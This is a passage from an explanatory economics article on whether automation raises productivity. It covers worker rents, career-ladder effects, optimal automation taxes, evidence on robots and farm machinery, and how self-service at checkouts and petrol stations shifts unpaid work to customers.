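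By this measure, workers in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while those with postgraduate degrees lost few. If a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than other groups, its average wage fell by about 20 percent relative to theirs, after controls for education, gender and changes in the mix of industries.

To find out how much of this fall was lost rent, they first compare people within the same group. The lowest earners probably receive no rents, so automation should lower their wages only by reducing demand for the whole group. Better-paid members may also lose rents. For every 10 percentage points of lost tasks, wages fell by about 16 percent near the bottom of a group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Wages at the 99th percentile fell about as much as those at the bottom, which fits the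 theory if machines couldn't do some of the best-paid tasks. From this pattern, they estimate that displaced workers had earned 37 percent more than they could have earned elsewhere, or 28 percent more after allowing for differences in job quality.

They then test whether automation moved people into jobs that pay lower rents. Since nobody observes rents directly, they use three kinds of proxy: pay differences between jobs, pay lost after a layoff, and how rarely people quit.

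| Proxy | Estimated rent in the jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Pay differences between industries and occupations, for similar workers | 39% |
| Pay that workers lost after losing a job and finding another | 20% |
| How rarely people quit for another job | 28% |
| How rarely people quit into unemployment | 45% |

Their central estimate is 35 percent. They attribute 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, and the lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points.

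### What the rents did to productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised US TFP by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that 60 to 90 percent of this gain was offset because workers moved out of high-rent jobs. The net rise was 0.3 to 1.3 percent. Total US TFP grew by roughly a third over the same period, so nearly all of that growth must have come from something other than automation, such as better tools or new products.

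The result depends heavily on the size of the rents:

| Assumed rent | TFP gain from cost savings | TFP loss as workers change jobs | Net change in TFP | Change in consumption | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | −1.8% | +1.3% | +1.9% | +15.9% |
| 35% | 3.0% | −2.7% | +0.3% | +0.5% | +14.4% |
| 50% | 3.0% | −3.5% | −0.5% | −0.7% | +13.2% |

Because GDP includes the additional machines, it rises by more than 13 percent even in the last row, where TFP and consumption fall. In the $25 example, if statisticians count the machine as investment, GDP goes up by $20 an hour while the amount left to consume goes down by $5. Wasteful automation can therefore raise GDP for as long as firms keep paying for the machines, even though it lowers output net of their cost.

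Average wages change by the same percentages as consumption in this model. With rents of 35 percent, automation raised the average wage by about 0.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent if workers had lost no rents. Wages for men without a college degree fell by 8 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

How large must a cost saving be to outweigh the lost rent? Leaving aside knock-on effects on other groups, the paper's formula for one group of workers reduces to

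$$d\ln \text{TFP}=s\,\delta\,\big[(1+\rho)\,\pi-\rho\big]$$

Here *s* is the group's share of national income, δ is the share of its tasks that machines take over, π is the saving as a fraction of the old labour cost, and ρ is the rent as a fraction of what the workers could earn elsewhere. In the $30 example, ρ is one half and π is one sixth. The bracket equals minus one quarter, which gives the $5 loss when multiplied by the $20 the worker could earn elsewhere.

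TFP rises only if π, the share of the labour cost that machines save, is greater than ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the rent. With rents of 35 percent, machines have to save at least 26 percent of the labour cost, whereas any saving is enough in the competitive benchmark. A typical so-so technology would save much less than 26 percent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume an average saving of 30 percent, just above the level at which automation would leave TFP unchanged. The figure comes from their earlier research on industrial robots, and they apply it to all automation, including office software, because they lack comparable data on other technologies. If the average saving was 20 percent, their estimates would imply that automation lowered TFP by roughly 0.7 percent. If it was 40 percent, they would imply that automation raised TFP by roughly 1.3 percent. Because the finding that automation did almost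 nothing for productivity depends on this assumption, it is less secure than the finding that displaced workers lost unusually good jobs.

### Rents or skills?

High pay may also reflect ability. Pay differences between industries are the proxy most affected by this problem, because some industries may attract better workers. Pay losses after a layoff are more convincing evidence because they compare the same person before and after. They also give the lowest estimate, 20 percent, which corresponds to the more optimistic TFP gain of 1.3 percent.

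The estimates from quitting are not fully independent, because Acemoglu and Restrepo convert quit rates into rents using the relationship between quit rates and pay differences in their own data. They get a similar answer, 31 percent, when they instead use another research team's estimate of how quitting responds to pay.

Comparing the same person's pay in two jobs doesn't distinguish a rent from the value of skills that are useful in only one of them. A typesetter might earn $30 an hour but produce only $20 an hour elsewhere because no other trade needs typesetting. The typesetter would rarely quit and would lose a lot of pay after a layoff, so the job would appear to pay a rent. But if a machine could do the work for $25 an hour and wages were flexible, the typesetter would accept $25 and stay, and the economy would waste nothing. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) treat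 the pay that people lose when they change occupation as lost skill, and wages in their model adjust freely.

It matters, then, whether employers responded to automation by cutting pay or by cutting jobs. The comparison within groups captures both, while the proxies capture only movements between jobs, because Acemoglu and Restrepo hold each job's rent constant. If employers had mostly cut pay, the proxies should have given much smaller estimates than the comparison within groups, but the two sets of estimates overlap. This is good evidence that many wages did not fall enough to save the jobs. It is weaker evidence about the size of the rent, since the proxy estimates range from 20 to 45 percent and the implied effect on productivity differs greatly between those two figures.

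Hardship seems to explain little of the pattern. Adjusting the first two proxies for job quality lowers the estimates only from 39 to 37 percent and from 20 to 19 percent. However, the adjustment uses 1977 survey data averaged by industry, so it misses differences within an industry, such as those between a factory's furnace room and its offices.

### Losing the bottom of the career ladder

Output can also fall when nobody earns a rent. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy where wages are flexible, people can borrow freely, and firms compete. Output still falls in the long run if machines take over junior work and save firms only a little money.

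Workers in the model live for two periods and choose between two sectors. In the traditional sector, pay is the same in both periods and experience makes no difference. In the modern sector, people have to do junior work in the first period before they can do senior work in the second. They differ in how productive they would be in the modern sector, so those with the most aptitude for it choose it. The modern sector's output is

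$$Y=S^{\alpha}(J+k)^{1-\alpha}$$

*S* is senior labour, *J* is junior labour, and *k* is junior work done by machines, each unit of which costs χ. Every senior was once a junior, so in the long run there are equal numbers of each. Without machines, the junior wage is 1 − α and the senior wage is α, which is higher because the model assumes that α is greater than one half. Firms start to automate when χ falls below 1 − α. The wages then become

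$$w_J=\chi,\qquad w_S=\alpha\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\chi}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

Juniors can't earn more than the machines cost. Seniors earn more because firms now use more junior-level work for each senior, which makes seniors more productive. When automation saves firms very little, it adds almost no income, so seniors gain about as much as juniors lose.

The table gives an example with α equal to two thirds. The interest rate is about 3.5 percent a year, so $1 earned twenty years into a career is worth 50 cents at the start.

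| Yearly pay | First half of career | Second half | Total | Value at the start of the career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional career | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Modern career, before automation | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Modern career, with machines 4% cheaper than juniors | $28,800 | $61,200 | $90,000 | $59,400 |

This person was undecided between the two careers before automation. The machines leave total pay in the modern career almost unchanged but delay more of it, so the person now chooses the traditional career. Wages in the model equal what people produce, so this person's average yearly output over a working life falls from $45,000 to $40,000. People with a stronger aptitude for modern work stay in the modern career and produce about as much as before. Total output falls because fewer people gain experience.

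Asriyan and colleagues prove that, in their model, automation that is profitable for the firm always lowers the economy's output when the saving is small enough. The old way of organising production is still available, but people move away from it because wages have changed. They call the outcome "immiserizing", a term economists already used for growth that leaves a country worse off.

A sufficiently good machine always raises output. In the example, if the interest rate stayed the same, the modern career would regain its original value once machines cost 62 percent less than juniors used to earn. Output would recover before then, because the people who stay in the modern sector would produce more. If machines took over senior work instead, even a small saving would raise output, because pay would shift towards the start of the career and encourage more people to gain experience.

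The result still holds if careers last longer than two periods, or if people can enter senior jobs directly at lower productivity. Direct entry may deepen the fall in output because some people would skip their training. The result also holds with limits on borrowing, which can make the fall larger or smaller. They make it harder to live on a junior's pay, but they also reduce the demand for loans and so lower interest rates.

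### Applying the model to robots

To gauge how much this might matter, Asriyan and colleagues fit their model to the American economy of 1980 and then introduce robots. They treat paid employment as the modern sector and being out of the labour force as the traditional one. They estimate that robots can do 21 percent of the tasks in junior occupations and 6 percent of those in senior ones.

In the calibration, if robots cut the cost of these tasks by 30 percent, total output, including work done at home, rises by 2.6 percent. It would have risen by 3.5 percent if people had chosen careers by average pay over a lifetime, so delayed earnings reduce the potential gain by about a quarter. Market output, which is closer to GDP, rises by only about half a percent. Total output falls only if robots save much less than 30 percent, so the calibration does not imply that robots have made the United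 States poorer.

The effect is larger when young workers place less value on future pay. Asriyan and colleagues set the interest rate at 10 percent a year, close to what Americans pay on personal loans. At that rate, a dollar of pay twenty years away is worth about 15 cents today. The model's equation for the undecided worker implies that each person who leaves the modern sector lowers lifetime output by about 23 percent at this rate, but by only about 10 percent at a rate of 3.5 percent. Many young people discount the future heavily or have no access to cheap credit, but the estimate is probably towards the high end.

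The model also predicts that robots push 4.5 percent of people out of the labour force. Among American men aged 20 to 59, the share outside the labour force rose by almost exactly that much, from 10.4 percent in 1980 to 15.0 percent in 2019. But other causes very likely contributed to the rise, as Asriyan and colleagues accept, so the model probably overestimates the effect of robots.

They also compare American industries using census data from 1970 to 2020. For each industry, they measure how much the jobs most exposed to robots in 1980 were concentrated among younger workers, controlling for the industry's overall exposure. Employment fell by about a further 10 percent in industries where exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated among the young. In these industries, the average age of workers rose and individual workers' pay grew faster from year to year.

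All three findings fit the model, but the first two would also appear if firms hired fewer young people and nobody changed their career plans. The third, steeper pay growth, is more specific to the model. None of the tests measures whether the economy ended up with too few experienced workers or lower output. Evidence on the employment of young workers exposed to AI would have the same limitation, since fewer junior jobs today may not lead to a shortage of experienced workers later.

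### Who would lose if a government stopped it?

In the career-ladder model, output rises at first. The economy still has all the senior workers who trained before automation, and cheaper junior work now supports them. Some young people also move straight into traditional jobs, where they produce more than they would have as juniors. Output falls below its original level only when the smaller cohort reaches seniority, which takes about twenty years in the robot calibration.

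Asriyan and colleagues show that this path is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. A ban on the machines would hurt existing seniors, who get the higher senior pay without ever having received the lower junior pay. The example of the undecided worker in the earlier table shows why a fall in long-run output can still be efficient. Choosing the traditional career adds $10,000 a year to output in the first half of that person's working life and subtracts $20,000 a year in the second. If $1 twenty years later is worth 50 cents, the gain and the loss are equal in value.

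Everyone who begins a modern career after the change is worse off than they would have been without the machines. A government could reasonably decide that their losses matter more than the seniors' gains, but it would be choosing between generations. It could avoid that trade-off only if the market were also failing in some other way. Other economists have modelled such failures, including contracts that don't reward firms for the full value of the training they give.

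Beraja and Zorzi find such a problem in displaced workers' limited ability to borrow. In their model, automation raises output in the long run, but firms introduce it too quickly. When machines take over an occupation, its workers' earnings fall, then partly recover as they move to other jobs, sometimes after unemployment or retraining. The workers can't borrow as much as they would like against that recovery.

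Suppose that delaying a machine leaves a displaced worker $10,000 better off this year and $11,000 worse off next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent the delay looks wasteful, because $10,000 today is worth only $10,500 next year. A worker with rent to pay and no savings might still prefer the delay. Firms ignore this when they decide how much to automate, because they value future income at the market interest rate, which reflects the choices of people who can save and borrow freely.

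In the theoretical version of the model, a government can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. It taxes automation, which raises the displaced workers' income early on, and slows their movement into other occupations to protect the wages of people already there. The government cannot do this with a tax on automation alone.

Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best tax on investment in automation, in an economy like that of the United States, starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax raises the half-life of the transition, a measure of how long automation takes to spread, from 16 years to 22. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

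The overall gain is 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent in a 2022 draft of the same paper, which suggests that the figure is sensitive to how they build the model. To help displaced workers as much through wage supplements, the government would need to give each worker about $20,000 on average. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for its existing programme for workers displaced by trade.

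## Did earlier waves of automation follow this pattern?

Earlier waves of automation took many tasks away from workers, but the evidence that they failed to raise productivity is much weaker. Farm machinery in the nineteenth century came with a huge increase in output, and industrial robots have probably raised productivity in manufacturing. Office software and single-purpose machines are more likely examples of so-so automation. Economists can show that these technologies took over work, but they have mostly assumed the size of the cost saving instead of measuring it.

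### American labour demand since 1947

The wage bill equals total output multiplied by labour's share of it. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo use this identity to split growth in the US wage bill per person into the effects from their model.

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
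| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

The effects don't add up exactly to the total, because labour demand also changes when spending moves between industries and when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. The productivity effect here is the growth of output per person from every source, including new medicines and better management, so it is broader than in the model.

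Until 1987, new tasks created almost exactly as much demand for labour as automation removed. Displacement then accelerated, especially in manufacturing, and fewer new tasks appeared. The gap between the two effects, 0.35 percent a year, adds up to about a tenth of labour demand over thirty years. According to the NBER digest, the wage bill per person has been almost flat since 2000.

So-so automation would produce this combination of more displacement and slower productivity growth. But annual growth in the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points mostly because productivity growth slowed, which accounts for 0.86 points, while the worse balance between lost and new tasks accounts for 0.34. The decomposition doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed. The economist Robert Gordon, for one, blames slower gains in schooling and a lack of recent inventions as important as electricity.

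Mediocre machines can explain only a small part of it. Suppose machines took over work worth 0.70 percent of the wage bill each year, wages made up 60 percent of income, and the machines saved 30 percent of the old labour cost, as Acemoglu and Restrepo usually assume. TFP would then have risen by about 0.13 percent a year. If the machines had saved twice as much, TFP growth would have been another 0.13 points higher, and output growth about 0.2 points higher once firms had invested more in response. That is less than a quarter of the 0.86 points to be explained.

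### Inferring lost tasks from the labour share

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer lost and new tasks from changes in each industry's labour share. They first estimate how much wages and the cost of capital should have changed the share, then attribute the rest of the change to tasks lost or gained. Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent over five years, although rising wages should have lifted it to 61. The unexplained fall is 4 points, or about 6.6 percent of the expected share. They count an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

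The method counts an industry that loses 5 percent of its tasks to machines and gains 3 percent in new ones as having 2 percent displacement and no reinstatement, so it can understate both. Unrelated rises and falls in the labour share add to both estimates. The difference between the two estimates is more reliable than either one.

A bigger problem is that labour shares can fall without new machines. If an industry pays $60 in wages for every $100 of value added, and its firms use their market power to raise value added to $105 without producing more, the labour share falls to 57 percent. The method would record almost 5 percent displacement. Employers with enough power to hold down pay could produce a similar result.

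Restrepo answers that most of the fall in the US labour share was in manufacturing, which had the smallest rise in estimated markups. That is a good argument against markups as the main cause, though it doesn't address employers' power over pay. However, the labour share of the median firm has not fallen since the 1980s. The national share fell because firms with low labour shares grew. Dominant firms charging more could explain this, but so could automation with a fixed cost that only large firms could afford.

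More direct evidence comes from a 2022 study of wage inequality by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which uses government records of the equipment and software in 49 industries. Robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery (machines with one function, such as cash machines) account for about half of the fall in labour shares across industries from 1987 to 2016. The relationship holds after controls for markups, sales concentration and the decline of unions. Automation was therefore probably a major cause of the fall, but a good part of what is counted as displacement in the decomposition may be something else.

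### Industrial robots

Economists have studied robots more closely than any other kind of automation, partly because an industry federation counts them by country and industry. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets in the United States, *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries across countries, and *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) studied Germany. Other researchers have compared individual firms. The table uses a French study from Restrepo's review as an example.

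| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Pay | Output or productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 722 US local labour markets, 1990–2007 | About 6 fewer per robot locally, 3.3 nationally | Wages fall 0.77% locally and 0.42% nationally per extra robot per thousand workers | Productivity up 0.33% in traded goods (calculated from a model) |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant fall in total, smaller share for low-skilled workers | Wages rise | Labour productivity growth up 0.36 points a year, TFP up, prices down |
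| Dauth and colleagues | German industries and local labour markets | 2 fewer in manufacturing per robot, offset by services | Wages and labour share fall | Labour productivity up |
| French firms, in Restrepo's review | Manufacturers with and without robots, 2011–2014 | Up 10% at firms with robots | Average wage unchanged, labour share down 4.3 points | Value added up 20% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each American area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1970 and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. Comparing areas by the number of robots they actually had could mislead, because factories may buy robots when local conditions change for other reasons. The most exposed areas had not been on a different path before 1990, and the results hold without Detroit, the most exposed of all. Other investment in equipment and computers did not have the negative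 effects that robots had.

The local loss of six jobs per robot includes jobs outside factories. In the model, about two-thirds of the fall in local labour demand comes from builders, shops and other services that lose customers when factory pay falls. The national figure of 3.3 is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and the income robots generate. It is also less certain, because it depends on how the model links one area to another.

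The table's 0.33 percent productivity gain comes from that model, in which robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent. *Robots and Jobs* took the 30 percent figure from a consulting firm's survey of the evidence, so the study is good evidence of displacement but adds little independent evidence about productivity. The gain is small mainly because there were few robots, only about one more per thousand workers by 2007. The estimated national job loss was also small, at about 400,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent of the population.

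Graetz and Michaels did measure productivity. They estimated that robots added 0.36 points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5 percent over the fourteen years, and they also found higher TFP and lower prices. If they are right, robots were not so-so automation. But when Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reran the analysis in *Robots at Work?*, they found that it relied heavily on comparing factories with sectors that had almost no robots, such as construction and education. When they looked only at manufacturing, the estimated link between robots and labour productivity fell from 0.66 to 0.02, and the link with TFP disappeared.

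When Bekhtiar and colleagues allowed for differences in the age and sex of the workforce, the productivity gains reappeared, but the effect on wages became negative. They found no effects for 2008 to 2015. Robots probably raised productivity in manufacturing before 2008, but the estimates vary too much with the method to show by how much.

American industry data support the same conclusion. In Restrepo's summary, an industry that went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, the level in metalworking, increased its value added by 12.5 percent and cut employment by 6.25 percent. Output clearly rose more than slightly, though TFP rose by less than these figures might suggest because some of the extra value added pays for the robots.

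In Germany, each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, similar to the American estimate for manufacturing alone, but total employment did not fall. In *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues attribute much of the offsetting job growth to local services that sell to other businesses. Manufacturers hired fewer young people rather than putting existing workers out of work, and some retrained their staff for other occupations.

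Restrepo suggests that German robots may have brought larger productivity gains, or that regions using robots benefited from being near the companies that make and install them. In the second case, the difference in employment comes from where the robot industry is located and is little evidence of the robots' quality. Wages and the labour share still fell in Germany, so workers lost ground relative to the owners of capital.

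### Why firms that automate often hire more people

Most studies of individual firms find that those that buy robots grow. Besides the French result, Restrepo reports that manufacturers that bought robots raised employment by 10 percent in both Spain and Denmark, and raised sales by 25 percent in Spain and 20 percent in Denmark. Labour's share fell in both groups of firms. At the Danish firms, the part of the wage bill going to production workers, such as welders and assemblers, fell by 20 percent within five years.

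These results don't show that robots create jobs overall. Suppose two factories each employ 100 people to make 100 chairs a week, and customers will buy 200 chairs in total. One factory installs robots, so it needs only 80 people for every 100 chairs. It cuts its price and sells 130 chairs, which takes 104 people. Its rival sells 70 chairs and needs 70 people. The factory with robots has added four workers, but total employment has fallen from 200 to 174.

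Restrepo's model gives the changes for a firm relative to competitors that don't automate:

$$\text{change in sales}=(\varepsilon-1)\,\tau,\qquad \text{change in jobs}=(\varepsilon-\sigma)\,\tau-d$$

Here τ is the firm's TFP gain, *d* is the share of its workers' tasks that machines take over, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers respond to the firm's price. It is large when customers switch suppliers easily. In that case, even a small cost saving can bring in enough new business to outweigh the displaced tasks.

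If σ is one half, the French firms' growth of 20 percent in output and 10 percent in employment is consistent with a TFP gain of 5 percent when ε is 5, but only 2 percent when ε is 11. In both cases the machines take over a little more than a tenth of the workers' tasks. Firm growth is therefore much better evidence of how much work the machines displaced than of how much they raised productivity.

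The 5 percent figure also looks too high. Pay was roughly 43 percent of value added at these firms, so the automated tasks had cost only about 5 percent of value added. The robots would have had to be almost free to save that much. Either customers responded very strongly to lower prices, or some of these firms were already growing faster than their competitors. Restrepo accepts the second explanation as a real possibility.

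In other studies, firms invested in machinery and grew, but their labour share did not fall. A Finnish programme that subsidised equipment raised sales and employment without changing the mix of workers. Restrepo thinks the firms bought the machines to make new products, so workers lost few tasks. French firms that imported more automation equipment also hired more people, and their labour share did not change. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who studied the French firms, think the growth in sales outweighed the displacement, while Restrepo thinks these firms were mostly adding to equipment they already had.

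Restrepo's reading is plausible, but it could be circular. If economists stop classifying an investment as automation whenever the labour share doesn't fall, the investment can't count as evidence against the claim that automation lowers the labour share. The Finnish case is stronger because the firms' reasons for buying the machines are independent evidence.

### Large effects on wages, a small gain in productivity

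Robots are only a small part of automation. The 2022 inequality study also covers specialised software and dedicated machinery, and uses the same 500 groups of American workers as the later research on worker rents. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks, its wages fell by about 15 percent relative to other groups between 1980 and 2016, and its employment rate fell by 4.4 percentage points. Lost tasks account for about half of the changes in wages between groups, much as in the later research.

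In the model, the average wage rises only 6 percent over 36 years despite these large shifts. With a constant cost of capital, workers receive the whole productivity gain. If wages are 60 percent of income, a 6 percent rise therefore means automation raised TFP by about 3.5 percent in total, or 0.1 percent a year. The estimate leaves out worker rents, which in the later research cancel 60 to 90 percent of the gain.

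In *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) use the small productivity gain from automation to argue that it helped cause the sharp rise in American graduates' wages relative to those of other workers. The standard explanation is that technology made graduates more productive at everything they did. From 1963 to 1987, this would have required TFP growth of at least 1.9 percent a year, but actual growth was only 1.2 percent. Automation of less educated workers' tasks could have produced the same rise in relative wages with TFP growth of as little as 0.54 percent a year. From 1987 to 2016, displacement could account for nearly a fifth of the shift in demand towards graduates while adding only 0.11 percent a year to TFP.

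These productivity gains again depend on the assumed saving of 30 percent. At that saving, a TFP gain of 3.5 percent means that machines took over work that had cost almost 12 percent of national income. The total can be small even if the machines were good. Relative to the pay they replaced, these machines would have saved six times as much as the supermarket's $76 checkout.

### When farm machines replaced harvest hands

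Reapers and threshing machines took over some of the heaviest work on American farms in the nineteenth century. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that 100 bushels of wheat took 233 hours of labour in 1840 and 108 in 1900. These figures overstate the gain in TFP because they leave out the cost of horses and machines. But the wheat harvest grew more than sixfold between 1849 and 1899, as settlers ploughed new land and machines let a family harvest far more acres.

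Farming employed more than half of American workers in 1850 and about a third in 1910, but the number of farm workers rose for most of that time because the farmed area was growing so quickly. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that labour's share of value added fell in agriculture but rose in industry, where factories needed people for many new kinds of work. Demand for labour grew because output expanded and new tasks appeared, neither of which was due to the mechanical reaper alone.

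New work helps displaced workers only if they can do it. *Unpacking Skill Bias* finds that industries with more new tasks shifted their demand towards workers without degrees before 1987 and towards graduates afterwards. A machinist in 1990 had much less chance of becoming a programmer than a farmhand in 1890 had of getting factory work.

Even when new work is available, it may come too late for the people displaced. When American cities introduced mechanical telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Research cited in Restrepo's review found that the employment rate of women who already had these jobs later fell by 8 percentage points, and many of those who found other work were paid less. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have a job as young women had been before the change.

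### Which technologies were so-so?

| Technology | Did workers lose tasks? | Output relative to all inputs | So-so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery | Yes | Probably rose a lot | No |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Yes | Probably rose | Probably not |
| Industrial robots | Yes | Probably rose, by a disputed amount | Probably not |
| Subsidised machinery in Finland | Few, if any | Not measured, but sales rose | No |
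| Specialised software and dedicated machinery | Yes | Assumed to rise a little | Possibly |

Robots are the hardest case to classify. In the United States, their productivity gains were too small to prevent a fall in employment and wages, which is the danger Acemoglu and Restrepo warned about. But robots save 30 percent of the cost of the labour they replace, which makes them much better than machines barely worth buying. Acemoglu told MIT Sloan that robots "increase productivity" and "are very important for continued growth", although they also destroy jobs.

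Computer-controlled machine tools spread through American metalworking in the 1970s and 1980s and took over the work of semi-skilled operators. According to Restrepo's summary, a 10-percentage-point rise in these tools' share of an industry's machine tools was associated with 24 percent more output and perhaps 4 percent fewer workers. Exposed areas lost metalworking jobs, but their total manufacturing employment didn't fall.

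Office software is the most likely of these technologies to have been so-so, but the evidence is incomplete. The economist Michael Webb estimated that between 1980 and 2010, employment in the occupations most exposed to software fell by 7 to 15 percent relative to the median occupation, and wages by 2 to 6.5 percent. These figures don't measure what the software cost or how well it did the work, so we can't tell whether it saved 30 percent of the pay it replaced, which would make it comparable to robots, or 5 percent, which would make it no better than the $76 checkout.

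## Who does the work when customers serve themselves?

In self-service, customers do work that employees used to do, usually with a machine. A welding robot does the welding itself, but a supermarket self-checkout still requires someone to find each barcode, scan the item and pack the bag. Customers now do this work unpaid, and their time is not counted in the shop's costs or in productivity statistics. Self-service can therefore save a firm money and raise its measured productivity even when it takes more human time than before.

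Firms pass work to customers partly because the work is hard to automate. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) points out that many service tasks need a person on the spot who can recognise objects and adapt to the situation, but that this person need not be an employee. The customer is always there and knows what they want. In *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) apply that term to machines that shift a task to customers instead of performing it. Telephone menus and chatbots can also shift work in this way.

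The practice is much older than computers. Grocery customers once handed a list to a clerk, who measured and packed everything on it. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly store in Memphis, where shoppers took goods off the shelves themselves. Work also moves from customers to staff. People who buy a ready-made salad pay a supermarket's staff to do work they would otherwise do at home.

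### The shopper's time as an input

A shop can't produce a sale without a customer. For this reason Oi (1992), in *Productivity in the Distributive Trades*, argued that the customer belongs in the production function, the equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs:

$$X=f(L,K,N)$$

A shop's output depends on its employees' labour, its capital and the work its customers do. Official statistics count the employees' labour and sometimes the capital, but not the customers' work. If a shop shifts work from employees to customers, its measured productivity rises because that work is no longer counted.

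Customers pay for this input in time. Oi describes a model in which they care about the full price of a good:

$$P^*=P+Vt$$

Here *P* is the price at the till, *V* is the value of an hour of the shopper's time, and *t* is the number of hours the purchase takes. If a $40 basket takes half an hour to buy and the shopper values time at $12 an hour, the full price is $46. If the shop cuts its service and the trip takes five minutes longer, it has to charge $39 for the basket to keep the full price the same. In a competitive market, it would have to do this or lose customers.

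The economist Sherwin Rosen, in a published comment on the paper, showed how badly the usual statistics can mislead. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, American petrol stations opened for only a few hours a day and drivers queued for fuel. Sales per hour of paid work would have risen sharply, even though drivers were getting much worse service. Longer shop hours, by contrast, lower measured productivity because staff spend more time waiting for customers, but they let people shop when it suits them.

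### An extra minute at the checkout

In the supermarket example, replacing four cashiers with the $76 machines saves the shop $4 an hour. If each of the 200 customers an hour spends one extra minute at the checkout, together they spend an extra 200 minutes, or three hours and twenty minutes. At $12 an hour, that time is worth $40, ten times what the shop saves.

| Per hour | Shop's saving | Value of customers' time | Total |
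|---|---|---|---|
| $76 machines, one minute longer | +$4 | −$40 | −$36 |
| $76 machines, one minute longer at the till but two minutes less in the queue | +$4 | +$40 | +$44 |
| $30 machines, one minute longer | +$50 | −$40 | +$10 |

The $76 machines are worth having only if they add less than six seconds to the average customer's checkout. The $30 machines, which save the shop $50, are worth having if they add less than 75 seconds. A small change in customers' time can therefore matter much more than all the money a mediocre machine saves by replacing cashiers.

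Shorter queues can reverse the result. A shop can leave machines on all day without paying anyone to staff them, so more checkouts may be open when a crowd arrives. If customers spend an extra minute scanning but two minutes less in the queue, they gain $40 an hour. But if the shop cuts so many cashiers that the queues grow, customers spend more time both scanning and waiting.

Lower prices can also leave customers better off, if the machine saves the shop more than the customers' extra time is worth. An extra minute is worth 20 cents to each customer. The $76 machines save only 2 cents a customer, so customers would lose out even if the shop passed on the entire saving. The $30 machines save 25 cents. If the shop takes 22 cents off the average bill, it keeps 3 cents and the customer gains 2.

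People also value their time differently, and some like doing things for themselves. If a shop keeps enough staffed lanes open, customers will mostly use the machines when the queue is shorter or they don't mind the work, so the average loss will be less than 20 cents. If the staffed lanes close, customers can't avoid the loss this way. According to *The cost of convenience* (Ulrich, 2026), a Canadian grocery workers' union has reported that some companies deliberately understaff their tills to push shoppers towards the machines. If so, heavy use of self-checkout is poor evidence that customers prefer it.

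### Who pumped the petrol?

Most American petrol stations had switched to self-service before self-checkout became common in supermarkets. About 8 percent of stations offered self-service in 1972, and 80 percent did in 1992. The evidence on these stations is unusually good because the retail census recorded how much fuel each one sold with and without an attendant. Basker and colleagues used roughly 150,000 station records from the censuses of 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, which also gave the number of pumps and employees.

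Basker and colleagues treated filling a car as a job that takes about four minutes and needs a car, a pump and a worker in the same place. The worker can be an attendant or the driver. The census didn't record how many employees were attendants, so they compared how a station's total employment varied with its full-service and self-service sales. They allowed for convenience stores, repair shops, and lasting differences between stations.

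Self-service stations needed about a quarter fewer attendants for the same sales. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need four attendants if they filled every car, and three if drivers filled their own. The one-quarter figure comes from the estimate with the most controls. Other estimates range from about 17 percent to just over half, so it is much clearer that self-service saved labor than how much it saved.

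Self-service raises a gas station's measured output per employee because drivers pump the gas themselves. To correct for this, Basker and colleagues reduced each station's self-service sales by 23 percent. Uncorrected productivity was 7.5 percent higher than the corrected figure in 1977 and 20 percent higher in 1992. They conclude that the shift of work to drivers inflated measured productivity by 12.5 percent over the fifteen years, or about 0.8 percent a year.

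This is a large bias, but it probably doesn't explain most of the industry's improvement. Oi reports that official labour productivity at petrol stations grew by 4 percent a year between 1963 and 1987. The years and measures differ, but a bias of 0.8 percent would be about a fifth of that growth. Stations also got bigger and stopped doing repairs, which need a lot of labour per dollar of sales.

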